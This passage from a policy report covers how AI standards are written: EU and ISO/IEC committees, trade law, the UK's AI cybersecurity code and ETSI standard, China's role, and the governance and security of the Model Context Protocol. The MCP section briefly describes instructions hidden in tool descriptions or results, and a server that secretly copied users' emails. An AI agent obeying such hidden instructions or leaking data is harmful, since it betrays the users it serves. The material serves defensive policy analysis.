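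Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in European standards work. Small Business Standards, which received €1.65 million a year for all its standards projects, leads the working group on risk and quality management. ETUC, which represents workers and received €366,000, leads the task group on inclusiveness. The environmental group mostly just follows the AI work. A large technology company can easily afford to send several full-time specialists.

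The campaigners want JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude AI companies and the technical knowledge they bring. That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts, but not against publishing who employs them. The Commission's only comment on disclosure was that someone would have to assess how it would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

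### Who can read the standards

CEN and CENELEC's national members sell standards to help pay for their work, so people may have to pay to read a text with legal effect. Public.Resource.Org, an American charity that publishes laws and standards online, and the Irish group Right to Know challenged this. They asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused.

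In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour, holding that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is therefore an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission now accepts that it must release such standards when someone asks, but it doesn't have to publish them all, and standards bodies don't have to stop selling them. ISO and IEC, whose texts are the basis for many European standards, went to the EU's General Court later that year to challenge the Commission's decision to release some of these standards.

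The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when cited, so the right of access doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It also argues that releasing these documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On this view, people have a right to see an AI standard only after it is cited, when it is too late to change it.

They can comment earlier through the enquiry, which is open even to people who don't belong to a national standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The arrangements vary by country. The Finnish comment period for the risk management draft ran from 10 May to 9 July 2026, according to SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026). In Germany it ran from 11 September to 11 November. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) listed copies of the draft from €173.40, although DIN normally lets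 registered users read drafts online without buying them.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wasn't satisfied with the Commission's answer on transparency. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court hadn't decided whether the public interest also covers minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about whether the Commission could legally require more openness from CEN and CENELEC. The Commission could at least try to make more openness a condition of its next request for standards, before the two bodies start drafting.

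## How do governments act inside the international bodies that write AI standards?

A government outside Europe has no say in the standards that JTC 21 writes for the EU, but it can have a say in SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, whose texts are the starting point for several of those standards. Many of the national bodies that vote in SC 42 are private, so officials may have to persuade a group of companies before their country takes a position.

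### How SC 42 turns a proposal into a standard

In 2025 Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, counted 45 participating members of SC 42 and 25 observers. Each participating country has one vote, whatever its size. A new standard normally goes through these stages:

1. A national body proposes the topic. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and usually at least five must promise to supply experts.
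2. A working group of those experts writes a draft. National bodies nominate them, but they are supposed to argue as engineers and not as delegates.
3. The national bodies comment on a committee draft, and the group revises it, sometimes more than once.
4. The national bodies vote on a nearly finished text over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
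5. If the text has changed technically since then, they hold a final yes-or-no vote.

ISO and IEC have standard timetables of 18, 24 and 36 months for developing a standard, as well as some shortcuts. For example, an outside organisation can skip the early drafting by submitting a finished specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that this route involves less scrutiny, which makes it easier for a company to get its own text through, and that it is still slow compared with AI development.

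### Where officials come in

The American and British members, ANSI and BSI, are both private organisations. A committee of companies, universities and government agencies, including NIST, decides the American position on AI. The British government recognises BSI as the national standards body under a formal agreement, but officials sit on BSI's AI committee alongside the other members.

China's member is the Standardization Administration of China, which is part of the state's market regulator. An institute under the industry ministry runs the domestic committee on AI. Chinese companies supply many of the experts, but the government can cast the country's vote without first persuading them.

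In all three countries, an official who wants to change a standard's text should probably join the working group, because a country can only accept or reject the text at the final vote. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) suggests that the government institutes that test advanced models could advise their national standards bodies or get their own staff nominated as experts. When she wrote, these institutes had hardly been involved in SC 42.

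A government has only its own country's vote, but some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that multinationals influence several votes by placing experts on different countries' national committees.

### The ITU, where governments are the members

In the ITU, governments cast their countries' votes themselves. Companies and universities can pay to join the technical work and can approve routine technical standards largely among themselves, but governments decide on standards that affect policy or regulation. The finished standards are free to read.

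The ITU's AI work has mostly covered topics close to telecommunications, such as how to build machine learning into a network. The ITU also set up a group on AI for health in 2018 to create benchmarks for medical algorithms, and it runs an annual summit called AI for Good.

Fort thinks SC 42 is a more promising place for AI safety than the ITU. She cites criticism that the ITU's procedures are too weak to stop poor or politically motivated proposals, and reports that some major American companies have left it. Those companies aren't neutral judges, because they have more influence in bodies that industry runs. The ITU has an advantage for countries with few AI companies, because a government gets a seat there without needing an industry to fill a national committee.

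### Why trade law gives international standards extra weight

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade makes ISO and IEC standards harder for governments to ignore. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) says the agreement requires member countries to use international standards. Roberts and Ziosi say only that it encourages them to, and point to broad exceptions in Article 2.4.

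Under the article, a country that writes a technical regulation must base it on a relevant international standard if one exists, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows the standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can try to prove otherwise.

The EU, for example, once allowed only one species of fish, found mainly in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". Peru complained that an international food standard let it sell a related Pacific species under the name "Peruvian sardines". In 2002 the WTO ruled for Peru, and the EU changed its regulation.

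A similar dispute over AI is possible. The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't suit the AI Act. If another country complained, the EU would presumably argue that the standard was inappropriate for protecting people's rights, and it might well win. The agreement also covers goods but not services, so it may not apply when a company sells access to a model over the internet. The WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, so a country that loses can leave the case unresolved by appealing.

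Trade law gives a government a reason to help write an international standard even if it has no plans to regulate, because other countries may later have to explain why they departed from that standard. But no trade rule requires a country to regulate AI.

### What SC 42 has produced for safety

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard published in December 2023, is the best known of SC 42's standards. To get a certificate, a company must manage its risks, assess how its systems could affect people and society, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of where data came from, and the company can leave out a control if it explains why.

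The company also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum test score for a model and no limit on how dangerous its abilities can be. The company doesn't have to publish what it finds. Anthropic and other developers have obtained certificates. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the auditing firms.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing. Its overview, published in late 2025, applies an older set of software-testing standards to AI. Another part, still a draft at the end of 2025, covers red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail or misbehave. It is meant to help testers plan and carry out these exercises and could make different testers' reports easier to compare, but it won't set a limit on how many attacks may succeed.

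Both texts are technical specifications, a category ISO uses when a field isn't settled enough for a full international standard. Committees review these sooner than full standards, which is useful for subjects like red-teaming, where current attacks may not work on next year's models.

The draft format for reporting AI incidents, ISO/IEC 25870, is even narrower, and it doesn't require anyone to report them. A government that wants reports has to require them itself, and it could then use this format instead of designing its own.

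### From a British code to a European standard

The UK found a quicker way to get its own text into an international body. In May 2024 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI and said it wanted to turn the code into a global standard. The draft built on guidelines from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA.

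DSIT took comments from 15 May to 9 August and received 123 responses. According to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of the 116 people and organisations that answered the question about its overall plan agreed and 11% disagreed. These figures may overstate industry's support, because techUK, a technology trade association, counted as one respondent however many members it spoke for. techUK (2024) said most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code.

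DSIT changed the text in response to the comments. It added a thirteenth principle, on what to do with data and models once they are no longer used. It replaced the term "data controller", which already has a meaning in data protection law, with "data custodian". It also added a category for people who are affected by an AI system but don't use it.

Many respondents wanted more detail. DSIT kept the code short and commissioned a separate implementation guide instead, partly because it believed a majority thought the draft was detailed enough. But by its own figures, only 45% said it was, 32% said it wasn't and the rest didn't know.

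techUK's *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence* had reported that DSIT meant to submit the code to a standards body in September 2024. DSIT actually published the final version on 31 January 2025 and then took it to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. It chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI also admits government departments as members, so British officials could present the text themselves.

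It then moved quickly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | DSIT publishes the final code |
| April 2025 | ETSI completes a technical specification, TS 104 223 |
| September 2025 | ETSI sends a draft European standard to national bodies for comments and a vote |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts it as EN 304 223 |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to publish or endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards |

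The specification kept the code's 13 principles in the same order, with only small changes to their titles. Oddly, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) listed 21 outside documents as "necessary for the application" of the specification, including an Amazon white paper and a beta version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. Read literally, that phrase tied a public specification to documents that companies had written for their own purposes.

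ETSI's European standard, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), fixed this by moving all 21 documents to a list of material that may be useful but isn't required for compliance.

A European standard carries more weight than a specification, because national bodies across Europe vote on it and then have to adopt it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says bodies in more than 30 countries gathered comments. But they had little time to see their objections answered. In Slovenia, public comment closed on 30 November, eight days before ETSI adopted the standard.

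### What the British text asks for

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as standards do. It requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, in case someone has planted harmful material in it, and to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. It recommends, but does not require, that they use independent security testers.

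The code, like JTC 21's draft on risk management, leaves some of the main judgements to the company. If a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) could be confidential, the developer must protect them in a "proportionate" way. An organisation can consider cost and its own risk tolerance when it chooses controls.

The code also covers attacks on AI systems but not most of the harm AI systems can do. A developer could meet every requirement and still release a model that helps people make weapons. This narrow scope probably helped DSIT get agreement, because developers and their customers both want to keep attackers out.

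ETSI says the standard can support the AI Act's rules on cybersecurity, but following it doesn't give companies a presumption of conformity. JTC 21 is writing a separate cybersecurity standard to provide that presumption.

Even so, the government got most of what it wanted less than 19 months after its first public draft. It brought ETSI a complete text that others had already criticised, and it promised to update its own code to match whatever ETSI agreed. NIST hopes to do something similar with its zero drafts. We don't yet know how many companies will follow EN 304 223, or whether it will prevent attacks.

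### Are these the right bodies for advanced AI?

Cihon makes the most optimistic case for using existing standards bodies. These bodies already have procedures for settling disputes between experts. Governments, customers and auditors also already know how to use the bodies' standards. A new global AI agency would have to build all of this.

His argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of standard. Some spread by themselves, because a phone is worth more when it can call every other phone, and nobody gains by leaving the network. Others, including pollution limits and most AI safety standards, have to be enforced because one party pays to comply and another benefits, as with the web accessibility guidelines.

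Companies can have reason to follow a standard even when no regulator enforces it. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries by 2017, even though certification could cost more than $100,000 per site. Companies paid because a certificate improved their reputation, including with regulators. But Cihon admits that ISO 14001 hasn't solved the larger environmental problems, and the number of certificates doesn't measure how much pollution the standard prevented.

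He also thought standards for safety in basic AI research were unlikely to appear without deliberate effort, because no customer demands them. The leading AI laboratories were absent from standards work in 2019. Six years later, Roberts and Ziosi heard much the same about OpenAI and several other developers.

Fort is less willing to rely on one body. She compares three groups of countries that could develop AI safety standards, largely through their safety institutes. A small group of allies would be fast and expert, and could agree on safety thresholds, but other countries might not accept the result. The United States and China could agree on more limited matters, such as how to respond to incidents, which might build some trust. SC 42 is the slowest of the three and has the least technical expertise, but more countries would accept its standards. She thinks the groups can work in parallel,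 and the allies could later submit their standards to SC 42.

Her first model works only if governments want it. The institutes joined an international network in 2024, but in December 2025 the network took "safety" out of its name and described its subject as measurement and evaluation. Its members could still agree on how to run a test, but they seem less likely to agree on which result should stop a release.

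Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards, and asked mostly about standards for bias in large language models. They conclude that ISO, IEC and the ITU should handle well-established problems, mainly through standards for procedures and management, while faster organisations, such as industry consortia and the government testing institutes, should write the detailed tests. A standard that gives the dimensions and performance requirements of a shipping container is enough to build and test one, but a standard for an advanced AI model may call for bias testing without giving the developer the specific test they need.

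Several interviewees doubted that SC 42 could settle questions of fairness. One said that a standard built on the American four-fifths rule would be illegal to use in Britain. Others said that taking part is hard. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to get comfortable with the process, and another contrasted well-paid company experts who work on standards for 80 hours a week with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Attempts to include more people had also slowed the work, because newcomers reopened questions that the group had nearly settled.

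Bias is a hard test case because countries disagree about what is fair. They disagree less about whether models should be protected from theft, so Roberts and Ziosi may be too pessimistic about security. But EN 304 223 supports their main conclusion. The standard is general, which is partly why ETSI finished it quickly, and it leaves the choice of tests to others.

The ETSI specification illustrates a weakness in their division of labour. If an international standard requires companies to use an outside test, whoever writes the test controls part of the standard. A consortium of developers could then make the test easier without any country voting on the change. Governments could reduce this risk by having the standard cite a fixed version of the test, but countries would then have to vote again whenever the test needs updating.

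### China's role

China has been active in SC 42 from the beginning. Beijing hosted the first meeting in 2018, and China leads the working group on computational methods. The committee's first chair worked for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, although ANSI runs the secretariat.

American officials have worried that China uses its participation in standards bodies to serve the state. Fort quotes a Carnegie Endowment report saying that the Chinese government has a record of trying to manipulate international organisations and has promoted its preferred standards through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Some Chinese local governments have also paid companies for getting international standards adopted, which encourages the companies to propose standards whether or not anyone needs them.

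The clearest examples come from the ITU. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were shaping its standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Some developing countries adopt ITU standards as policy, so a specification that suits one country's surveillance industry can spread widely. Also in 2019, Huawei and its Chinese partners proposed "New IP", a replacement for the internet's basic protocols. Critics said it would help governments control what people do online. Western governments and the IETF objected, and the ITU didn't adopt it.

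New IP is evidence for both sides. It shows that Chinese companies will take an ambitious and politically convenient plan to the body where governments have the most power, and that other members can stop such a plan.

China would find it harder to force anything through in SC 42, where it has one vote out of about 45 and a standard needs two-thirds support. Its experts also have to make technical arguments that others can answer. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to take part as well, since they want to sell their products abroad. China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, so it is using the committee's work at home as well as trying to influence it.

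It is hard to tell whether China has distorted any of SC 42's standards because, as Roberts and Ziosi note, the public can find out very little about who proposed a standard or helped draft it. Their interviewees complained about the influence of large technology companies, and a company with experts on several national committees may find it easier to shape a standard than a state with one vote does. Publishing who proposed and edited each standard would help outsiders check for undue influence by China or by companies.

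The United States has also weakened its own position. In May 2019 it put Huawei on an export blacklist, and American companies feared that discussing technology in a standards meeting with Huawei present could break the law. Some of their engineers held back or stayed away, while Huawei remained free to attend. The Commerce Department made an exception for standards work in June 2020 and had to broaden it in September 2022.

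## What can government do about agent protocols that companies already run?

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AI agents use more than any other protocol to reach other software, in November 2024. Other companies adopted it without waiting for a vote in standards bodies such as SC 42 or ETSI. A government that wants MCP to be safer has to influence a protocol that is already widely used and that no public body controls.

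### One tool call

An agent protocol sets the format of the messages an agent exchanges with tools, people or other agents. MCP mainly covers tools. Before it existed, developers often had to write separate code to connect each agent to each tool. With MCP, whoever runs a tool can write one small program, called a server, that works with any app that supports the protocol.

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to move a meeting to Friday:

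1. The app asks the calendar's MCP server what it offers. The server replies with a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the details it needs.
2. The app gives the model this list along with the user's request.
3. The model picks the tool for moving events and fills in the meeting and the new date.
4. The app may ask the user to approve. It then sends the call to the server.
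5. The server checks that the app has permission to use this person's calendar, makes the change and returns the result.
6. The app passes the result to the model, which tells the user that the meeting has moved.

The model reads the tool's description and the result as text, so a dishonest developer can hide instructions in either. A server can also do things its developer doesn't disclose. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that went through 15 versions before its developer added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. MCP's specification makes users responsible for understanding and approving what happens to their data, but few users could have spotted that change.

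### How MCP spread

OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, adopted MCP in March 2025. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, offering more than 170,000 tools. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers, though the comparison exaggerates MCP's importance because anyone can publish a server in an afternoon and many may have hardly any users. But MCP does benefit from the same network effect as TCP/IP, because each new server makes the protocol more useful to apps and each new app gives developers more reason to write servers.

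In April 2025, Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents give each other tasks and report back, even if different companies built the agents.

### Who controls MCP

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects at the launch (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A joined those projects in August 2026.

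The Agentic AI Foundation has eight "platinum" members, the most its charter allows: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Members* page lists the platinum fee as $350,000 and marks the tier "Not Available". Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects.

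Everyone else has much less say. Gold members pay $200,000 for a share in a single board seat, The Stack reported. Silver members have no seats. In February 2026 the foundation admitted 18 gold members, including Huawei and JPMorgan Chase, and 79 silver members, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). That brought the total to 146, Techzine's *Agentic AI Foundation, the home of MCP, grows to 146 members* reported. The board's chair works for AWS.

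Two lead maintainers have final authority over MCP and hold the position for life unless they choose to leave. Six core maintainers under them make the technical decisions. Anyone can contribute code, but only the lead maintainers can propose changes to how MCP is governed.

### How unusual is this arrangement?

Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond published their comparison of internet and agent protocols in October 2026. To study who controls MCP, they compared the foundation's charter, its membership rules and MCP's public governance documents with those of the IETF and two other foundations under the Linux Foundation. Those two foundations are the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts software for running programs across many computers, and the one that hosts PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models.

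| | Agentic AI Foundation | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on platinum members | Eight | None | None |
| Board seats for gold members | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Board seats for silver members | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Board seats for people who build the software | None reserved | Two elected, plus the head of the technical committee | One from the technical council |

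The Agentic AI Foundation also has a three-year "startup period". During this time, any of the three companies that contributed the first projects can veto changes to the charter, new policies, new projects or an increase in the number of platinum members. Bucknall and colleagues found no similar veto in the other two foundations.

Lifetime leaders are more common in open-source software. PyTorch has one too, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove the leader, while MCP's contributors have no way to remove a lead maintainer. Kubernetes, CNCF's best-known project, has a steering committee that its active contributors elect for two-year terms. The IETF gives outsiders more power than any of these, because randomly chosen participants select its leaders.

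One of the two lead maintainers also chairs the foundation's technical committee, and a core maintainer is its co-chair.

Bucknall and colleagues worry that the leaders could use this power to favour their employers' products, block features that would help a competitor, or delay a security measure that their employers don't want. They don't claim that anyone has done so. Unhappy contributors could legally copy MCP and develop their own version, but many of the companies they would need as backers already support the original.

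### The cost of adding security later

The paper's other main argument is that security becomes harder to add once a protocol is popular. HTTPS is one example, and there are three more:

- IPv6, a replacement for the Internet Protocol, has been a standard since 1998 and serves only about half of internet users. It isn't compatible with the older version, so early adopters had to run both.
- DNSSEC lets a computer check that nobody has forged the directory entry that turns a website's name into a numerical address. The IETF published it in 2005, and adoption is still below 10%.
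- RPKI lets networks check who is entitled to announce a route to a set of addresses. It has only recently reached 50% coverage.

IPv6 is the weakest of these examples, because it was mainly meant to provide more addresses, not better security. The list also leaves out secure protocols that caught on quickly. SSH, a secure way to log in to a remote computer, largely replaced its unencrypted predecessors within a few years of its release in 1995. Administrators who installed it protected their own passwords, whereas a network that adopts DNSSEC or RPKI mostly helps other people unless many others adopt it too. So it matters who would benefit from each security measure in MCP, as well as how many servers already exist.

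MCP's rules on authorisation, the permission check in step 5 of the calendar example, are an early example of the problem. In March 2025 MCP introduced an optional system based on OAuth, an IETF standard that lets an app use someone's account without knowing the password. The system relied on a method for registering apps automatically, which many server developers found hard to set up correctly. A later study tested servers that used authorisation and found a flaw connected with this method in 96.6% of them. Some of the flaws could let an attacker intercept the codes that grant access. The figure excludes the many servers with no authorisation and doesn't measure how often anyone exploited the flaws.

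In November 2025 MCP's maintainers switched to another method but kept the old one as a fallback, so that existing servers would still work.

A second dispute, in April 2026, was about servers that run on the user's own computer. The company OX Security found that MCP's official software passed the command for starting such a server to the operating system without checking it, so anyone who could alter the app's settings could make the app run harmful code. One proposed fix was to start only verified servers. Anthropic replied that MCP relies on the settings being trustworthy, so the app's developer has to protect them. This argument has some merit, since an attacker who can change those settings may already have considerable access to the computer. The fix would also have stopped every existing server of this type from starting until its author updated it, and the number of servers affected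 by such a change grows as people write more of them.

Bucknall and colleagues haven't measured whether MCP has built up a security deficit like the internet's, and say only that the conditions for one exist. The two histories also differ in that public money funded the internet's protocols over decades, while private companies developed MCP in months. No protocol can fix a model that obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Developers could reduce that danger by improving the model, but they update models so often that the weaknesses keep changing.

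### Could concentrated control make MCP safer?

Bucknall and colleagues accept that a small group's ability to decide quickly could help security, or even be necessary for it. MCP's maintainers replaced their authorisation method in eight months, far less time than the IETF usually needs for a standard. The ARPANET switch to TCP/IP also worked because one organisation could impose a deadline.

The maintainers have less power than the Defense Department did. They can change the specification and the official software, but they can't disconnect somebody else's server, which is presumably why they kept the flawed method as a fallback. If they decide not to act, as with the settings problem, nobody can appeal.

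The need for urgent repairs while MCP is growing is a good reason to let a few people make them. It is a much weaker reason for lifetime appointments or a limit of eight platinum members, since neither makes repairs faster. The foundation could keep a small technical team and still let contributors remove its leaders, as PyTorch does.

### What the open standards bodies are doing about agents

The IETF has started several pieces of work on agents, but none of it gives the IETF control of MCP or A2A. In October 2025 it formed the Web Bot Auth group to develop ways for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites (IETF, *WG Action*, 2025). Existing groups work on software identity and OAuth.

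A proposal for a new working group on agent communication went less smoothly. An early version, which Raggett (2026) forwarded to a W3C mailing list in January, listed A2A as the expected starting point. By 23 July, when supporters met in Vienna, the chairs were saying that the group could coordinate with the MCP and A2A projects but "cannot direct" them.

The proposal's presenters worked for Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba. One participant asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their protocols on a new IETF layer when they already handled this at scale. Another pointed out that MCP was about to drop the kind of session that the proposal would standardise. Stephen Farrell, a long-standing IETF participant, wanted to wait until somebody had shown that agents could pass permissions around safely.

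The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record a non-binding show of hands in which participants favoured forming a group by 154 to 51 but opposed its proposed scope by 124 to 38. While 137 people said they would write or review drafts, only 42 said they would implement the result, which is a bad sign for a protocol with established competitors. The organisers agreed to keep revising the scope on a mailing list.

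Another group, on how a program finds an agent and learns how to contact it, was further along but still only proposed. The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) set out a draft charter for comment until 31 August. The group would finish its protocol in December 2027, but wouldn't decide how to judge whether an agent is trustworthy. According to IETF minutes (2026), the security engineer Eric Rescorla complained at a July meeting that the plan solved the easy problem and left out the difficult ones.

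W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject* (2025) shows that its AI Agent Protocol Community Group was meeting by late 2025. Community groups can publish specifications, but these aren't official W3C standards.

### Telling AI companies not to train on a website

The IETF has a longer record on how publishers can tell AI companies what they may do with a website's content. Websites already use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, where they may go. But one crawler may collect pages for both a search engine and an AI model, and a publisher may want to allow only the first use.

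EU law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets publishers opt out of automated copying for purposes such as AI training. In a statement reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, Google says the EU's Code of Practice recognises robots.txt as a main way to opt out.

In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group, AI Preferences, to agree on a vocabulary for preferences about AI use of web pages and on a way to attach those preferences to the pages. The IETF's *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025) called the group's timetable compressed. The group's charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, excludes enforcing the preferences and auditing what companies train on.

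The group planned to finish in August 2025. Open Future, which has a staff member who co-edits the vocabulary, was fairly optimistic in *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) after a two-day meeting that July. But the group failed to reach consensus in its last call. According to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), it was "back to square one" by November and still disagreed about terms such as "AI output" and "search". It moved its deadline to August 2026 and cut many of the disputed terms. The August draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), *AI Preference Vocabulary*, still carried a warning that its contents did not reflect the group's consensus.

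The companies then went ahead on their own. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft for a single robots.txt entry that site owners can use to tell every participating company not to train generative models on their sites. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would honour it. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* reported that the IETF hasn't endorsed the draft and that the working group had put aside its own proposal for attaching preferences.

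Anthropic has started to implement the signal, and Microsoft will begin on 1 February 2027. Google plans to follow in 2027, and OpenAI said only that it would do so in "the coming months", according to Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*.

The signal has large gaps. If a site doesn't use it, companies may treat the site as having expressed no objection. The signal doesn't stop companies from collecting pages or affect content they already have. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains that a site that opts out may also lose its links in Google's Gemini app, because Google uses one control for both. In Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, accused the companies of using their combined weight to impose a de facto standard that nobody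 had reviewed.

Springer has a point about the process, but the companies did adopt the working group's definition of AI training. They accepted that part and mostly left out the harder question of AI systems that read a page to answer a user. That fits Nottingham's warning about leaving conflicts over values to engineers. Legislators will probably have to pass a law if they want publishers to control that use too.

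### Buying safer agents

A government can make security a condition of buying software that uses MCP. It could require that servers use the current authorisation method without the old fallback, and that apps warn users before connecting to an unverified server. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that agencies ask for verified or certified servers in critical systems.

The federal HTTPS order shows that a government can improve its own systems this way. There is less evidence that doing so would change the rest of the market. A supplier may sell the same safer product to everyone, but a hobbyist who publishes a free server has no contract to lose.

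The conditions also have to be testable, and agencies need to check what they are running, whereas under GOSIP they checked only what they bought. A test for the authorisation flaws seems feasible, since researchers have already run one on real servers. It's too early to require protection against every hidden instruction, because nobody can reliably provide it.

### Paying for testing tools and maintenance

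A free scanner could make MCP servers safer, much as Let's Encrypt made websites safer by offering free HTTPS certificates. It would help small developers who lack the expertise to set up authorisation correctly. The scanner would have to check every new version, because a malicious server can look harmless for a long time, as the Postmark server did. It would still miss some malicious code.

The United States could fund work on agent protocols through the National Science Foundation's existing open-source security funding. NIST says it is developing security evaluations to inform protocol design and help customers compare products. Neither approach has yet been shown to make agents safer. The best historical evidence for such funding is the Defense Department's support for TCP/IP software, though that came with an order to use TCP/IP.

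Public money would probably do more good in small projects than in MCP itself. At the listed price, the eight platinum members' fees come to $2.8 million, and these companies can easily pay for more.

Companies that make popular agent apps could also warn users about servers that fail a test, much as Chrome labels unencrypted pages. Such a warning would reach server developers all over the world, which governments can't do themselves. Officials can ask companies to add the warning and supply a reliable test for it.

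### Sending engineers

Governments could employ engineers to find flaws in MCP and write fixes. MCP accepts contributions from anyone, so officials wouldn't need a seat on the foundation's board. But they couldn't insist on an answer to an objection, as they could in an IETF working group that follows its own rules. They would have to persuade a few maintainers, who work for companies that belong to the foundation.

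An official may have more influence by working on OAuth at the IETF. MCP took its authorisation system from OAuth, along with the registration method that caused so much trouble. A simpler, safer registration method developed there could spread to MCP and many other products. The work would be slow and might come too late for servers that already exist.

Sending officials to the proposed group on agent communication looks less promising, unless the people who run MCP and A2A take part. There are small signs of interest. A supporter told the Vienna meeting that someone from MCP had suggested changes to the group's charter.

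### Using competition law

Competitors are generally allowed to agree on technical standards, because customers benefit when products work together, but they can break competition law if they use a standard to shut out a rival. In 1980 American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring brought about 230 extra people to a standards meeting to vote against plastic pipes, and won by four votes. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court decided that the steel companies weren't immune from competition law, even though many local governments routinely adopted the standard.

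The European Commission's guidelines are more relevant to how the foundation is set up. They say that a standards agreement will normally be acceptable if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to use the standard, and access is available on fair terms. MCP does well on the last two conditions, since it is voluntary and free. The limit on platinum members is harder to reconcile with open participation, but a competition authority would probably want evidence that the limit harmed somebody.

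No competition case over MCP seems to exist, and Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond found no abuse that would support one. A competition authority could still ask the foundation how it handles conflicts of interest, and an investigation might lead it to admit more members or end the veto early. This would do little directly for security, because competition cases take years and a ruling that opened up the board wouldn't fix insecure servers.

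## Which AI safety practices are ready to be standardised?

AI safety practices vary widely in how ready they are to be standardised. A compulsory test for MCP's authorisation flaws looks feasible, for example, but requiring agents to resist every hidden instruction would be premature.

Four conditions make a reasonable test of readiness:

1. People agree on what the main terms mean.
2. Two competent teams that measure the same thing get about the same result.
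3. There is evidence that following the practice reduces harm.
4. Someone other than the company can check whether it complies.

Children's car seats meet all four conditions. Engineers agree on what a car seat is, laboratories can repeat a crash test, accident records show that the seats save lives, and a regulator can buy one and test it. Some standards don't need to meet all four conditions. A vocabulary mainly has to meet the first, and a reporting format can be useful before anyone knows what counts as a good result.

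### How NIST ranks the topics

NIST published its own ranking, which has three classes, in July 2024 as part of a plan for international work on AI standards. The April 2025 edition, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025), made only minor editorial changes, and NIST's slides from March 2026 still use the same classes.

| Class | Topics |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology; measurement methods; records of where digital content came from; risk management; security and privacy; information about systems and data; training data practices; incident response plans |
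| Needed, but requiring more scientific work | Measuring the resources that models use; conformity assessment; test datasets |
| Needed, but requiring foundational work | Explaining models' decisions; how people and AI systems work together; comparing AI hardware |

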